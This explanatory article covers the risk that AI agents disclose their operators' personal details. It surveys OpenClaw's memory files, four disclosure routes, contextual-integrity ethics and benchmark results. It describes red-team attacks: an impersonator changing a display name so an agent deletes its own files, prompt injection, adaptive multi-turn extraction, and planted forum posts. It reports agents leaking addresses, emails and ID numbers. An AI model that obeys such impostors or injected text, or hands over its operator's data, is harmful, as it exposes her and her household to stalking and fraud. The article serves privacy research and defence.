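# Doxxing risk when an AI agent is asked for its human operator's personal information

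## What an AI agent knows about the person who runs it

Doxxing is revealing a person's identity or private identifying details, such as a home address, without that person's consent. An AI agent can do this to the person it works for. Suppose a freelance designer has an agent that sorts her mail and also answers questions in a public channel on Discord, a chat service. A stranger thanks the agent for its help there, then asks who runs it and where that person lives, so he can send her a small present. The agent has her name in its notes and her address in a dozen delivery confirmations. If it answers him in full, it will reveal her address without anyone having broken into her accounts.

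An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can send messages, read files and post as well as answer questions. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research on such systems, describes a loop in which the model chooses its next step towards a goal, takes it, checks the result and repeats until it has finished. The survey also explains that privacy is harder to protect in an agent than in a chatbot, whose maker only had to guard the final answer. An agent also passes private data through its queries, its memory notes and its messages to other agents, and data stored in one session can surface in a later one with a different person.

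The operator is the person who sets up an agent and for whom it acts, such as a designer whose agent sorts their mail. Researchers often call this person the "owner", "user" or "principal". AI companies also use "operator" for a business that builds a product on their model, such as an airline with a chatbot on its website, but the first sense is the one that matters for doxxing. An outsider is any person or agent that talks to the agent without authority over it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. In its two-week trial, twenty researchers tried to break a handful of agents that had mail and Discord accounts. The "owner" was whoever configured an agent and could change or revoke its permissions, and everyone else was a "non-owner". Outsiders need not be hostile, and most are colleagues, shops or other people's agents.

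Disclosure means passing the operator's personal information to an outsider, whether the outsider asked for it, the agent volunteered it or the agent revealed it indirectly. The term is broader than doxxing. An agent that gives a courier the delivery address on its operator's instructions has disclosed the address but has not doxxed anyone. Contextual integrity, the theory that privacy holds when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, tries to make this distinction precise.

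### Where OpenClaw keeps its operator's details

OpenClaw is an open-source framework for running a personal AI agent with memory, tools and messaging accounts. The operator installs it on a computer or a rented server and picks the language model. Large companies now sell the same kind of product. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud. OpenClaw is easier to study because anyone can read its code and documentation.

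A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the software has to give it information about the operator each time. When a message arrives, a program called the gateway assembles a single long text for the model to read. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions and background. OpenClaw copies several files from the agent's folder into this prompt. The conversation so far comes next, then the new message. The model then writes a reply or calls a tool. A stranger's question and the operator's profile can therefore be in the same text, and only the model's training and instructions keep it from using the profile to answer the question.

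The profile is a file named USER.md. An older version of OpenClaw's *USER template* had blanks for the operator's name, pronouns and time zone, followed by questions about what they care about, their current projects and what annoys them. It also included a reminder that the agent was "learning about a person, not building a dossier". The newer version replaces the blanks with instructions marked with dates, such as a preference for short progress updates, though it still invites "profile facts" and relationships. Operators who filled in the old form probably still have it, because setup creates only missing files.

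In addition to the profile, the agent keeps memory files, where it stores facts about its operator and past work that it can later quote. MEMORY.md holds durable facts and decisions. Daily logs hold rougher notes, and OpenClaw condenses useful material from them into MEMORY.md over time. The agent can write to all of these files, so an operator who never opens the folder may not know what is in it.

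How much of this reaches the model depends on the version and the setting. In the agents that Shapira and colleagues ran in February 2026, the profile and instruction files entered the model's context on every turn. According to the *Agent workspace* page of OpenClaw's current documentation, up to 4,000 characters of USER.md still load in every session, but MEMORY.md should load only in the agent's main private session, not in group chats. The daily logs stay out of the prompt until the agent searches them.

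An agent may still be able to find an address that its operator has kept out of these files. Shapira and colleagues note that an OpenClaw agent on a personal machine can by default use all the files, credentials and services on that machine; they ran theirs on isolated servers partly to avoid this. Many operators also connect a mailbox, which holds invoices, signatures and delivery notices that may include the address. When several people share an installation, OpenClaw lets each person keep a private profile, but the developers warn in OpenClaw's *User model* that this is "prompt selection, not filesystem secrecy". In any installation, leaving a fact out of the prompt changes what the model reads first, but the model can still use its tools to find that fact.

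### Who can write to the agent, and when it acts alone

OpenClaw connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Slack and Discord. Its defaults are fairly strict. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, an unknown person who sends a direct message gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores that person until the operator approves the code. The operator has to change the settings to open direct messages to everyone. On most channels, the agent also responds only in groups the operator has listed, and usually only when someone mentions it. The stranger in the opening example was able to message the agent because the designer had put it in a public channel.

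Approving someone to message the agent doesn't limit what that person can learn from it. By default, OpenClaw routes all direct messages into the main session so that an operator can switch from phone to laptop without losing the thread. If the operator approves a client or a neighbour, that person's messages join the same conversation as the operator's own. The main session also loads MEMORY.md, which holds the agent's long-term memory, so the rule that keeps this memory out of group chats doesn't cover an approved contact who writes privately. A setting gives each sender a separate session, and OpenClaw's security check recommends it when it detects several people writing in, but the operator has to turn it on.

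Email is even more open. The agents in the *Agents of Chaos* trial had their own email accounts, answered routine messages without help and passed unusual ones to their operators, so anyone with an agent's address could start a conversation with it. Outsiders can also influence an agent without writing to it, through prompt injection. They plant text in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an attachment, and the agent treats it as an instruction.

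Much of this can happen while the operator is asleep. OpenClaw wakes the agent at intervals for a "heartbeat", a turn in which the model checks whether anything needs attention. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's documentation gave a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, and listed the inbox, calendar and reminders as things to check. These turns ran in the main session, with its full history, unless the operator chose otherwise. By default, the text a heartbeat produces is not sent to anyone, but an agent with the messaging tool can send messages to other conversations and apps, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. However, Shapira and colleagues found that scheduled tasks frequently failed to run, and that people initiated most of what their agents did.

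Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that launched on January 28, 2026, gave OpenClaw agents a public place to post, comment and vote on a schedule. Operators can publicly link an agent to their own X (formerly Twitter) account. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used those links to match 10,659 agents with their operators.

### Why a displayed name proves nothing

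An agent can limit private details to its operator only if it knows who its operator is. It usually sees a name beside a message, and on Discord anyone can change their display name, though their user ID stays fixed.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether an agent called Ash could tell its operator, Chris, from an impostor. A researcher whose requests Ash had already refused changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash compared the account numbers and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier refusals, accepted the name and the tone of the messages as proof of identity, and deleted its own memory and configuration files on request. An attacker needs to find this weakness only once, although it was not obvious. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an operator before one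 succeeded.

Writing the operator's account number into the agent's standing instructions would partly close this gap on Discord, but it would not help with email or messages on other services, where the agent may have no stable number to compare. For people who share an installation, OpenClaw's developers state that a display name is "presentation, not proof of identity or authority". A claim to be the operator's sister is not proof either, nor is a claim to be the operator, writing from a borrowed phone after forgetting which address a parcel went to.

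### Four routes to disclosure

The operator's details can leave the agent by four routes, and they call for different defences.

In the simplest kind of leak, an outsider asks for the operator's name or address and the agent replies with it. The request is at least recognisable, so a model trained to protect private data can refuse it. When a researcher in the *Agents of Chaos* trial asked an agent outright for the Social Security number in an email, the agent declined.

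When asked to forward the whole email, the same agent sent it without redacting the Social Security number, bank account number or medical details. In this kind of leak, called document handover, an outsider requests a thread, an invoice or a log that contains the private detail. Other agents in the trial refused to transfer their configuration files but complied with most other requests from outsiders, so the files that look most sensitive may be better protected. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not measure how often they occur, so the pattern is only suggestive.

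Agents sometimes reveal their operators' personal information without being asked for it. In the same trial, a researcher wanted an agent named Doug to arrange a meeting with its operator. Doug refused, but revealed the operator's private email address in its reply. Rules about which questions to refuse don't prevent this kind of disclosure, because no question called for it. Moltbook is a natural place to look for such disclosures on a large scale, since agents there choose their own topics. Luo and colleagues report that 34.6 percent of the agents they studied had revealed sensitive personal information about their operators.

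The last route is to combine small details the agent has shared. For example, an agent mentions on Monday that its operator's trains are on strike, on Wednesday that she has a product launch, and on Friday that it is booking a vet for a greyhound. No single remark identifies her, but a patient reader who compares them all with a list of local design firms may find her name. The time zone that the old USER.md form asked for narrows the search further. If the agent is on Moltbook with a linked X account, the reader starts with a handle and only has to connect it to the street where she lives.

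An agent would probably miss this if it inspected one message at a time, because the harm comes from the messages combined. Giving each sender a separate session helps against the other routes but may make this one worse, because the model that writes Friday's remark can't see Monday's. The closest risk in Lahjouji and Colaco's survey is "compositional" leakage, which they count among the two least-protected risks for agents that handle data. The only mechanism they found that covers both is information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and restricts where anything derived from it may go.

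### Disclosure and breach

In all four routes the agent itself sends something. In a database breach, someone reaches the stored data directly, through a stolen password, an unprotected server or a publicly accessible backup, without the agent sending anything. OpenClaw's developers advise operators to back up the agent's folder to a private code repository. An operator who picks a public one by mistake exposes the profile and the memory files.

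Locks and patches prevent breaches however well or badly the model judges requests, but they do little against disclosure, in which the agent uses access that its operator deliberately gave it. Luo and colleagues draw a related contrast between most earlier work on AI and privacy, which concerned outside parties who extract or infer data, and the mechanism they describe, which works through ordinary use and needs no outside party.

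Some disclosures can look like theft. If an attacker plants an instruction in an email and the agent responds by mailing out its memory files, the incident is a disclosure because the agent wrote the message and could have withheld the data. It would be a breach if the attacker copied the same files from the server with a stolen password.

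## Why asking an agent for its operator's details is wrong and risky

The designer whose agent answers questions on Discord wants couriers to have her address, so it isn't a secret. The stranger's question is a problem because of who would receive the address and on what terms. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, set out a theory of these conditions, called contextual integrity, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and restated it in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019).

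### When an address may change hands

Nissenbaum uses "flow" as a neutral word for any transfer of information from one party to another. Each social setting, such as healthcare, friendship or trade, has its own norms about which flows are appropriate, and many of these norms are unwritten.

Comparing an information flow with a norm requires specifying five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as the subject's consent, confidentiality, a legal duty or a sale.

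Suppose the designer's agent gives her home address to a courier, to a man who has agreed to buy her old desk, and to a stranger on a forum. The sender, subject and type of information are the same each time, so the cases differ only in the recipient and the condition for sharing the address.

The courier receives the address to deliver a parcel, and everyone involved expects him to use it for that. If he sold it to a marketing firm, that new flow would have a different recipient and condition and would need its own justification. The buyer receives the address because he has made a deal with the designer and has to collect the desk. If the agent had sent it to everyone who asked about the desk, the condition (a completed deal) would not have been met. The stranger on the forum has no role in the designer's life that calls for her address, she has not agreed to share it with him, and no condition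 limits what he does with it. If the agent replies in a public channel, everyone who can read the channel also receives the address.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) applies the theory to agents that work across a person's apps. It points out that labeling an item as secret or not secret isn't enough when an agent should share it with the family group but withhold it from a colleague.

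Privacy norms apply to asking for information as well as sharing it. Nissenbaum gives the example that people don't ask their co-workers, even friends, about their salaries. So a request for a home address can be inappropriate even if no one answers it.

Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms, but she accepts a new practice that breaks one if it better serves the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. The stranger's request does badly on all of these. It gives him a slightly easier way to send a present but puts the operator's safety at risk. It also makes having an agent less useful. Nissenbaum observes that patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. Similarly, operators who fear leaks would probably keep their agents out of the mailbox, where much of the useful work is.

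Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argues that the theory is too indeterminate to serve as a legal standard. When a setting is too new to have norms, the analyst must pick an older one that resembles it, as scholars did when they compared search engines to public libraries. Diamantis expects well-funded companies to win court disputes over which analogy applies. An agent could likewise be compared to a private secretary or a firm's receptionist. Neither would give a caller the designer's home address, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that an agent shouldn't either. But a receptionist would confirm where she works and a discreet secretary might not, so the theory gives less guidance about an employer or a first name than its list of parameters suggests.

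### What doxxing takes from a person

*Doxing* (Douglas, 2016) gives the most useful account of the harm, but its definition of doxxing is too narrow for this subject. It defines doxxing as a third party's intentional release of someone's personal information onto the public internet. By that definition, an agent that privately gives a stranger its operator's details has not doxxed the operator, but the stranger would if he posted them.

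Douglas distinguishes three kinds of doxxing by what the victim loses. Deanonymising doxxing links a person to a pseudonym, which removes their anonymity. In 2012 the blog Gawker named Michael Brutsch as "Violentacrez", a moderator of notorious Reddit forums, and he lost his job. Targeting doxxing reveals where someone can be found, which removes their obscurity. It can lead to unwanted deliveries, assault, or "swatting", in which a hoax call sends armed police to the victim's door. Delegitimising doxxing releases intimate information to destroy a person's credibility. These kinds often occur together, as they did for the game developer Zoe Quinn. An ex-boyfriend published an account of their relationship, others released her personal details, and a long campaign of harassment followed. Douglas describes targeting as the means of harassment and delegitimising as its supposed motive.

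An outsider can ask an agent who its operator is, where she lives, and what she writes about her clients. Her legal name makes the other details easier to get, because the outsider can look it up in public records and search engines, even though "Who runs you?" sounds like the mildest of these questions.

Douglas puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to disclose. He accepts deanonymising or delegitimising someone only as far as is necessary to expose wrongdoing that the public has an interest in knowing about. People whom an agent has harmed may have a claim to its operator's name on these grounds. He rejects targeting altogether because it deliberately raises the risk of physical harm.

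That last argument depends on the word "deliberately". An agent that helps a stranger send a present isn't trying to hurt its operator, and the stranger may not be either. So the case against the ordinary request has to rest on what the operator agreed to and the risk she bears.

### Consent to use is not consent to pass on

The designer let her agent read delivery confirmations so it could track her parcels. She did not agree to let it tell people where the parcels go. In Nissenbaum's theory, consent applies to a particular flow of information to a particular recipient, and doesn't extend to other flows of the same information.

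*A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), by the legal scholar Daniel Solove, supports a similar conclusion. It lists separate privacy problems instead of seeking one definition, an approach Solove still defends against critics in *Against Privacy Essentialism* (2026). Two of the problems closely fit the agent's case. "Secondary use" is the use of data for a purpose other than the one for which the person shared it. "Breach of confidentiality" also involves the betrayal of a trusting relationship. Open Rights Group's summary of the article, also titled *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, says this makes it a different injury from the loss of reputation that disclosure can cause. Whether or not software can betray anyone, the designer relied on the agent, and her loss is the same.

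If the designer gave the agent the general job of dealing with people on her behalf, it has some authority to decide what to tell them. An assistant who had to ask permission before giving a courier her address would be little use. But that authority extends only to what the job needs. The agent can give the courier her address because doing so advances her errand, but it has no such reason to give it to the stranger, since that would help only him. When the need is less clear, as when a client wants a postal address for a contract, the agent can ask her.

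A detail also doesn't become public just because its owner has shared it with a person or a piece of software. Strahilevitz (2005), in *A Social Networks Theory of Privacy*, treats this as a question of degree. He argues that courts should use research on how information spreads through social networks to decide whether a person could reasonably expect a shared fact to stay private. An address in a mailbox that only the designer and her agent read would ordinarily not spread further.

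### What the agent can't check or take back

An agent can't easily tell a grateful stranger from a stalker, because a stalker will also say he is grateful. Even an honest asker may forward the operator's address or leave it in a chat log that other people read, and the agent can't control either.

Wrongly refusing a well-meaning person does far less harm than wrongly trusting a dangerous one. An agent that refuses can still offer to pass on a message, and the designer can send her address herself an hour later. If the agent gives the address to a dangerous person, he knows where she lives. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) describes how abusers have for decades bought home addresses from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, and used them to stalk, assault and even murder people. Dangerous askers are presumably a small minority, but refusal inconveniences honest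 people so little that the risk still justifies refusing everyone.

A leaked address is harder to fix than a leaked password, because the victim may have to move house. Douglas notes that personal details on the internet are easy to find and hard to remove, so a search for the victim's name may bring them up for years. Apologizing or deleting the agent's message doesn't remove copies of the details posted elsewhere.

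Other people also live at the address. The Nuremberg Files, a website that began in 1997, listed the personal details of American doctors who performed abortions and of their families. Sherman warns that information such as a child's school can lead violent people to a doxxing victim's relatives. The designer's partner and children presumably accept that couriers know where they live, but they never agreed to an agent telling strangers. It isn't clear that the designer could agree to that for them.

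The answer may also be false. In 2014 Newsweek identified Dorian Satoshi Nakamoto as the creator of the digital currency Bitcoin, who had used the name Satoshi Nakamoto. He has consistently denied it, but he lost his obscurity anyway. Douglas adds that out-of-date details can direct harassment at people who have no connection with the target. An agent could do this by quoting a delivery confirmation from the designer's previous flat, or by making up an answer, as chatbots have done with phone numbers. Nor should an agent protect its operator by inventing an address, because somebody may live there.

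### One request in fifty, and one person in a million

A low disclosure rate gives less protection than it seems to, because outsiders can keep asking. If each request independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one disclosure in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an illustrative *p* of 2%, that chance passes 50% at the 35th request and reaches about 87% by the 100th. With a *p* of 0.1%, it is about 10% for 100 requests but about 63% for 1,000.

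The formula assumes that requests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. If they aren't, its estimate could be too high or too low. Suppose that 2 agents in every 100 always answer and the others never do. A stranger who asks a single agent 100 times then has only a 2% chance of getting an answer. If he asks 100 different agents once each, he still has about an 87% chance, which matters if he doesn't care whose address he gets. But people also learn from refusals. In the *Agents of Chaos* trial, the researcher who posed as the operator Chris failed in one channel and succeeded by opening another. A persistent attacker's chance could well be higher than the formula gives.

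The other calculation concerns details that look harmless individually. Suppose the designer lives in a city of 1,000,000 people and her agent accidentally reveals her trade, neighbourhood and hobby.

| Detail | Share of residents who have it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| Neighbourhood | 1 in 50 | 40 |
| Hobby | 1 in 40 | 1 |

Independence here means that people in her trade are no likelier than anyone else to live in her neighbourhood or share her hobby, but real traits cluster. If 1 in 10 people in her trade live in that neighbourhood, 200 people remain after the second step and 5 after the third. The final count of one also requires the shares to be exact at every step. If the traits are distributed randomly, the designer should expect about one other resident to match her by chance, and the probability that nobody does is roughly 37%. A fourth detail that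 1 in 10 people share would raise that probability to about 90%. Three remarks may therefore leave a short list of people instead of one name, but someone could check that list quickly.

The argument from contextual integrity is weaker here than it was with the courier, since each remark may be appropriate where the agent makes it. Nissenbaum acknowledges this difficulty and borrows an example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person to confess to him admitted a murder. Later, a guest greets the priest warmly and says he was the first person to confess to him. A third guest who hears both remarks can work out who the murderer is, although neither remark reveals it alone.

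A detail can be dangerous even if it doesn't help identify the operator. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) show a research tool in ChatGPT finding the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Websites often ask for a pet's name when a user has forgotten a password, so knowing the name could help someone break into the owner's accounts.

### Refusals, curiosity and tests

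Asking an agent for its operator's details can be wrong even if the agent refuses and the stranger learns nothing. According to an essay from the Prindle Institute (2023), a person can act immorally by asking a question in bad faith or when it will do harm. On this account, the defence that questions can't be wrong because they make no claims confuses being false with being immoral.

A refused request may do no harm. *Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2011) sorts nearly all privacy harms into two categories: the unwanted feeling of being observed, and the unanticipated or coerced use of information against the person it concerns. A refusal gives the requester no new information to use. The designer might feel watched if she reads the log, but if she never reads it, neither of Calo's categories applies.

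Asking can still deserve criticism when it causes no harm. A man who tries a neighbour's door and finds it locked has harmed no one, but the neighbour is entitled to object. The same is true of someone who wants the operator's address for a bad purpose, or who keeps rewording the question until the agent reveals something. The criticism hardly applies to someone who asks once, out of friendliness, and accepts the answer.

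By asking the agent, the stranger goes around the designer. Had he asked her directly, she could have declined, changed the subject or asked why he wanted to know. Solove's taxonomy includes questioning, which he calls "interrogation" and which can be a harm even when little information spreads. That category fits this case badly because the harm he has in mind comes from pressure on the person questioned, such as a job applicant's fear of being turned down, and nobody is pressuring the designer. Sam Berstler, a philosopher at MIT, goes further and explores how merely asking can violate a right to privacy, in work featured on the podcast Philosophically Speaking.

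Someone who asks out of curiosity is less blameworthy, but answering them is no safer. Whether the question is appropriate also depends on who asks it. An ethicist at Penn State advised a parent that it was reasonable to ask their son about his experience of combat, though the same question would generally be inappropriate from a stranger. Douglas, following the philosopher Sissela Bok, holds that satisfying the public's curiosity is not by itself a public interest that can override someone's privacy. A curious person who only wants to thank the designer doesn't need her address, because the agent can pass on the thanks.

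Testing is more complicated, since someone has to find out whether agents leak. In the *Agents of Chaos* trial, researchers attacked agents that their own team was running on isolated servers. If someone tries the same thing on a stranger's agent and it leaks, the test itself has exposed the operator's information. The honest way to avoid this is to get the operator's permission, or to plant a fake detail and ask for that.

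### "It's public anyway" and "she took the risk"

Many home addresses are already in property registers, court files or data brokers' databases. If the stranger could have found the designer's address in five minutes, the agent's answer seems to add little.

How much risk an agent adds by revealing its operator's address depends on how hard the address was to find and what the stranger already knew. Nissenbaum answers the claim that "public is public" by comparing the five parameters of an information flow before and after it changes. A paper record in a courthouse and the same record online reach different recipients under different conditions. In the 1989 Reporters Committee case, the US Supreme Court similarly saw a "vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and a computerised summary in one place. Sherman explains that someone searching paper records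 has to know roughly where the target lives and visit a government building, while a data broker's customer needs little more than a name and a few dollars.

Even modest obstacles stop some people from finding an address. After Allegheny County in Pennsylvania removed the option to search its property database by owner's name, *I know where you live* (2011) tested whether ordinary users could still find a given person's address. Some could not, though the protection was limited. American states also disagree about how public an address should be. *Home Address Exemptions in State FOI Laws* (Gil, Smith and Badr, 2022) found that open-records laws commonly exempt the addresses of groups such as police officers, crime victims and minors, and that officials often, but not always, read general privacy exemptions as covering home addresses. Cuillier (2022) opposes blanket exemptions in *Home Address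 Exemptions are the Wrong Approach in Protecting Privacy*, but that argument concerns what governments should release from their own files and gives an agent no reason to release an address from a private mailbox.

The argument also has a gap that matters more for agents than for most sources. The register holds the designer's address, but a stranger who knows only her Discord agent doesn't know whom to look up unless the agent identifies her. The argument is strongest for details the operator has published alongside the agent, such as a studio address on the website that links to it, because repeating them reveals almost nothing new.

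The other reply is that the designer chose to run an agent, gave it her mailbox and put it in a public channel, so she accepted what might follow. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, criticises the same reasoning about websites because it assumes that people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. Operators are probably less able to do this than website visitors. The designer may not know what her agent has stored about her, let alone what it will later say to a stranger. Mireshghallah and Li give an example of how little such agreement can mean. With some chatbots, pressing "thumbs up" on a reply allows the company to keep the whole conversation for training.

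The reply has some force when the operator understood the risk. A security engineer who knowingly connects her personal mailbox to an agent that anyone can message has a weaker complaint against the software's developers than a beginner who kept the default settings. But the reply is a much weaker defence of the person who asks for her details. A cyclist accepts some risk of a collision when she rides to work, but that doesn't give drivers permission to hit her. The engineer's flatmates also didn't accept the risk she took.

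## Controlled experiments on whether agents disclose

Researchers measure how often agents leak personal information by inventing an operator, since they can't give the agents real people's secrets. They write a profile with a name, an address, a salary and perhaps a diagnosis, and put it in an agent's memory or mailbox. Then they give the agent a task and read what it sends. Because they wrote the profile, they can recognise any private fact the agent discloses from it.

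Most of these experiments follow contextual integrity, under which disclosing a fact is a leak only if the fact is inappropriate for the recipient. The researchers, or a language model they use, first mark which facts are appropriate for each recipient. Then either a program searches the agent's messages for the inappropriate facts, or a language model, called a model judge, labels whether the messages disclose them. A model judge catches paraphrases that a text search would miss, but it also makes mistakes.

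The percentages measure different things. Some teams count the people whose secret was disclosed, and others count successful requests, tasks with at least one leak, or posts. The choice matters because even a low leak rate per message can make a leak likely over many messages.

Early benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) looked at short episodes. PrivacyLens (2024) turned privacy norms into brief stories and simulated agent records, and AgentDAM (2025) checked whether agents on websites used private data that their tasks didn't need (Guo, Chen and colleagues, *AgentCIScope*, 2026). *Loyal Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that face a strategic opponent, reports that PrivacyLens found substantial leakage even when prompts asked for privacy.

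### Outsiders who keep asking

*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) tested how much private information an outsider could get from an agent through repeated questioning. The agent received a task and a person's records, with each item labeled as disclosable or not. A second language model played the outsider. Over up to 100 exchanges, it adapted its questions to the agent's previous replies while appearing to conduct ordinary business. A third model, which had been given the secret information, monitored the conversation for disclosures.

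In one scenario, the agent worked for a hospital and answered questions about a claim from an outsider, an insurer. The agent ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The outsider extracted the patient's family medical history in 65% of cases when it planned several questions ahead, and in 75% when it planned only the next one. An earlier method using unconnected questions succeeded in 15% of cases, although it also had 100 attempts. In the other scenario, the agent arranged a job interview using the candidate's calendar. Outsiders who planned their questions in either way learned about confidential meetings in 35% to 45% of cases and about the candidate's other interviews in 55%. The earlier method revealed neither.

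Each figure is based on only 20 invented people. The 75% represents 15 of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Even so, the gap between 75% and 15% is too large to be explained by chance. If each unconnected question had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 of them would have worked on about 63% of people, rather than 15%. Either the chance per question was much smaller than 1%, or an agent that refuses one question tends to refuse similar ones. In both cases, an outsider gains more by learning from the replies than by asking many times.

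With the agent unchanged, replacing the outsider's 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised its success rate at obtaining the medical history from 55% to 90%. The successful conversations mostly consisted of systematic follow-up questions, broad questions and plain requests, and did not need elaborate deception. In the calendar scenario, the outsider that planned ahead was most productive after 10 to 20 exchanges, whereas agents dealing with an honest party usually finished in two to five and leaked nothing. Agents could probably avoid many of these leaks by ending the conversation when the errand should be over.

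The agent revealed some secrets without stating them. In one conversation, it mentioned that a patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the outsider correctly inferred depression. An outsider built to make such inferences identified the patient's mental health condition in 70% of cases, but it also guessed a condition when the patient had none. Someone inferring an operator's identity from hints could similarly settle on the wrong person.

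*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested agents that negotiate with companies. It had an agent plan a trip, buy a home or arrange insurance for each of 12 invented users. The companies' agents worked 611 requests for private details into the negotiations, each with a plausible reason. The travel results differed widely between models.

| Model | Requests that obtained the private detail | Required parts of the trip planned |
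|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 83.1% |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. Their table supports this only loosely, since Claude Sonnet 4 planned almost as much of the trip as GPT-5 but leaked far less.

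Relevance to the task made a clearer difference. In the insurance negotiations, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed details that were useful for the plan in 94% of attempts, related but unnecessary ones in 83%, and unrelated ones in 58%. The first figure is high partly because the scoring is strict. The judge counts a leak if an agent is too precise, even about something it was right to mention. For example, an agent helping a couple buy a house may say that they need a guest room, but not that the wife's parents visit every month from Vancouver.

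In both experiments, the outsider had real business with the agent, unlike the stranger on Discord. The disclosure rates for unrelated details are probably the closest guide to the stranger's case. For Claude Sonnet 4, they were 58% in insurance and 72% in property, but the requests usually came after two or three rounds of cooperation, which a stranger would first have to establish.

### Errands with no attacker

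An agent can also leak information during an ordinary task for its operator, when nobody is trying to trick it. Goel and Gurevych built 117 such tasks in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Each task has a recipient, some items that the agent must send and others that it must leave out.

The 15 agents tested leaked in 67.9% of errands on average, and 12 of them leaked in more than half. How well an agent completed errands was a poor predictor of how often it leaked. Claude Opus 4.7 sent everything required in 81.2% of errands and leaked in 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sent everything required in 96.6% and leaked in 98.3%. A low leak rate can also be partly due to refusals. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of all errands, but it declined 41.9% of them and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

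These agents read a text description of the apps and wrote a single message. Goel and Gurevych also had two Claude models operate the apps on screen, but many runs ran out of steps before the agent sent anything. Of the runs that produced a message, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked information in 6 of 14 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, the operator asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send someone the remaining items on a to-do list as a status update. It sent all 12, including the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. The instruction was loose enough that a hurried human assistant might have done the same, but details like a vet and a dry-cleaner can help a patient reader work out where someone lives.

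The test's errands came from a search program that repeatedly rewrote them and favoured those on which other models had leaked, so they are harder than ordinary work. The 67.9% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents leak in daily use, and Goel and Gurevych recommend using the rates to rank agents.

### A simulated forum of 2,533 agents

An agent on a forum like Moltbook reads many other agents' posts before writing its own. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) built a simulated forum to test whether reading those posts changes what an agent discloses.

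The experiment used 2,533 self-introductions from an early snapshot of Moltbook, turning each into an agent with its own habits and vocabulary. Every agent had an invented human operator with about 97 private facts about identity, money, health, work and other areas. Roughly equal numbers of agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. On each of 25 simulated days, the software activated some of the agents. Each activated agent received its character, its notes and its operator's whole profile in the system prompt, then browsed, voted, posted and replied until it stopped or reached its action limit.

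The agents wrote 111,209 posts and replies. About 2,500 of these, a little over 2%, disclosed something about the agent's human, and the total grew steadily throughout the run. Identity details appeared in 1,496 items, employment in 921, schedules in 812 and mental health in 767, with some items in more than one group. In the community for introductions, over 16% of items disclosed something, compared with fewer than 2% in communities about memory and agent tools. An introductions community gives an agent a reason to talk about its human even if nobody asks.

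In a second experiment, Priyanshu and colleagues froze the forum and placed one agent in it at a time. They tested seven models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and preview versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. They also planted posts in which other agents casually shared details about their humans, with enough votes to put the posts at the top. They compared five levels of planting: no posts, one post in the busiest community, posts in the top three communities, posts in the top five, and one post in every community.

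Each of the seven models went through 1,000 runs. The runs combined the five levels with ten invented people and five limits on the number of actions, with or without an instruction to protect privacy, and with or without subscriptions to communities that matched the person's interests. Most models disclosed more in longer runs. At 50 actions, several had leakage rates of around 50% to 60%, while those that leaked less stayed at 20% to 30%. The rates varied little with whose profile the agent held, ranging from 27.8% to 36.4% across the ten people.

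Priyanshu and colleagues call their counts an upper bound, mainly because the judge, a small model called GPT-5-nano, was given each post and the human's profile but not the surrounding thread. It therefore couldn't check whether a remark fit the conversation. False positives could greatly inflate the count in the free-running forum, where disclosures were rare. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of the clean items, those errors would account for about 1,100 of the 2,500 reported disclosures. The judge may also have missed some disclosures, so the counts are probably, but not certainly, an upper bound.

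*Got a Secret?* (2026) isn't entirely clear about what counts as a disclosure. The paper describes a judge that flags whether a post reveals information in a given area, such as health or finance, but the project page gives a stricter rule, under which a post must state the entire value of a fact. An agent's remark that its human works in hospitals might count under the first rule, but it wouldn't under the second unless that was the whole recorded fact.

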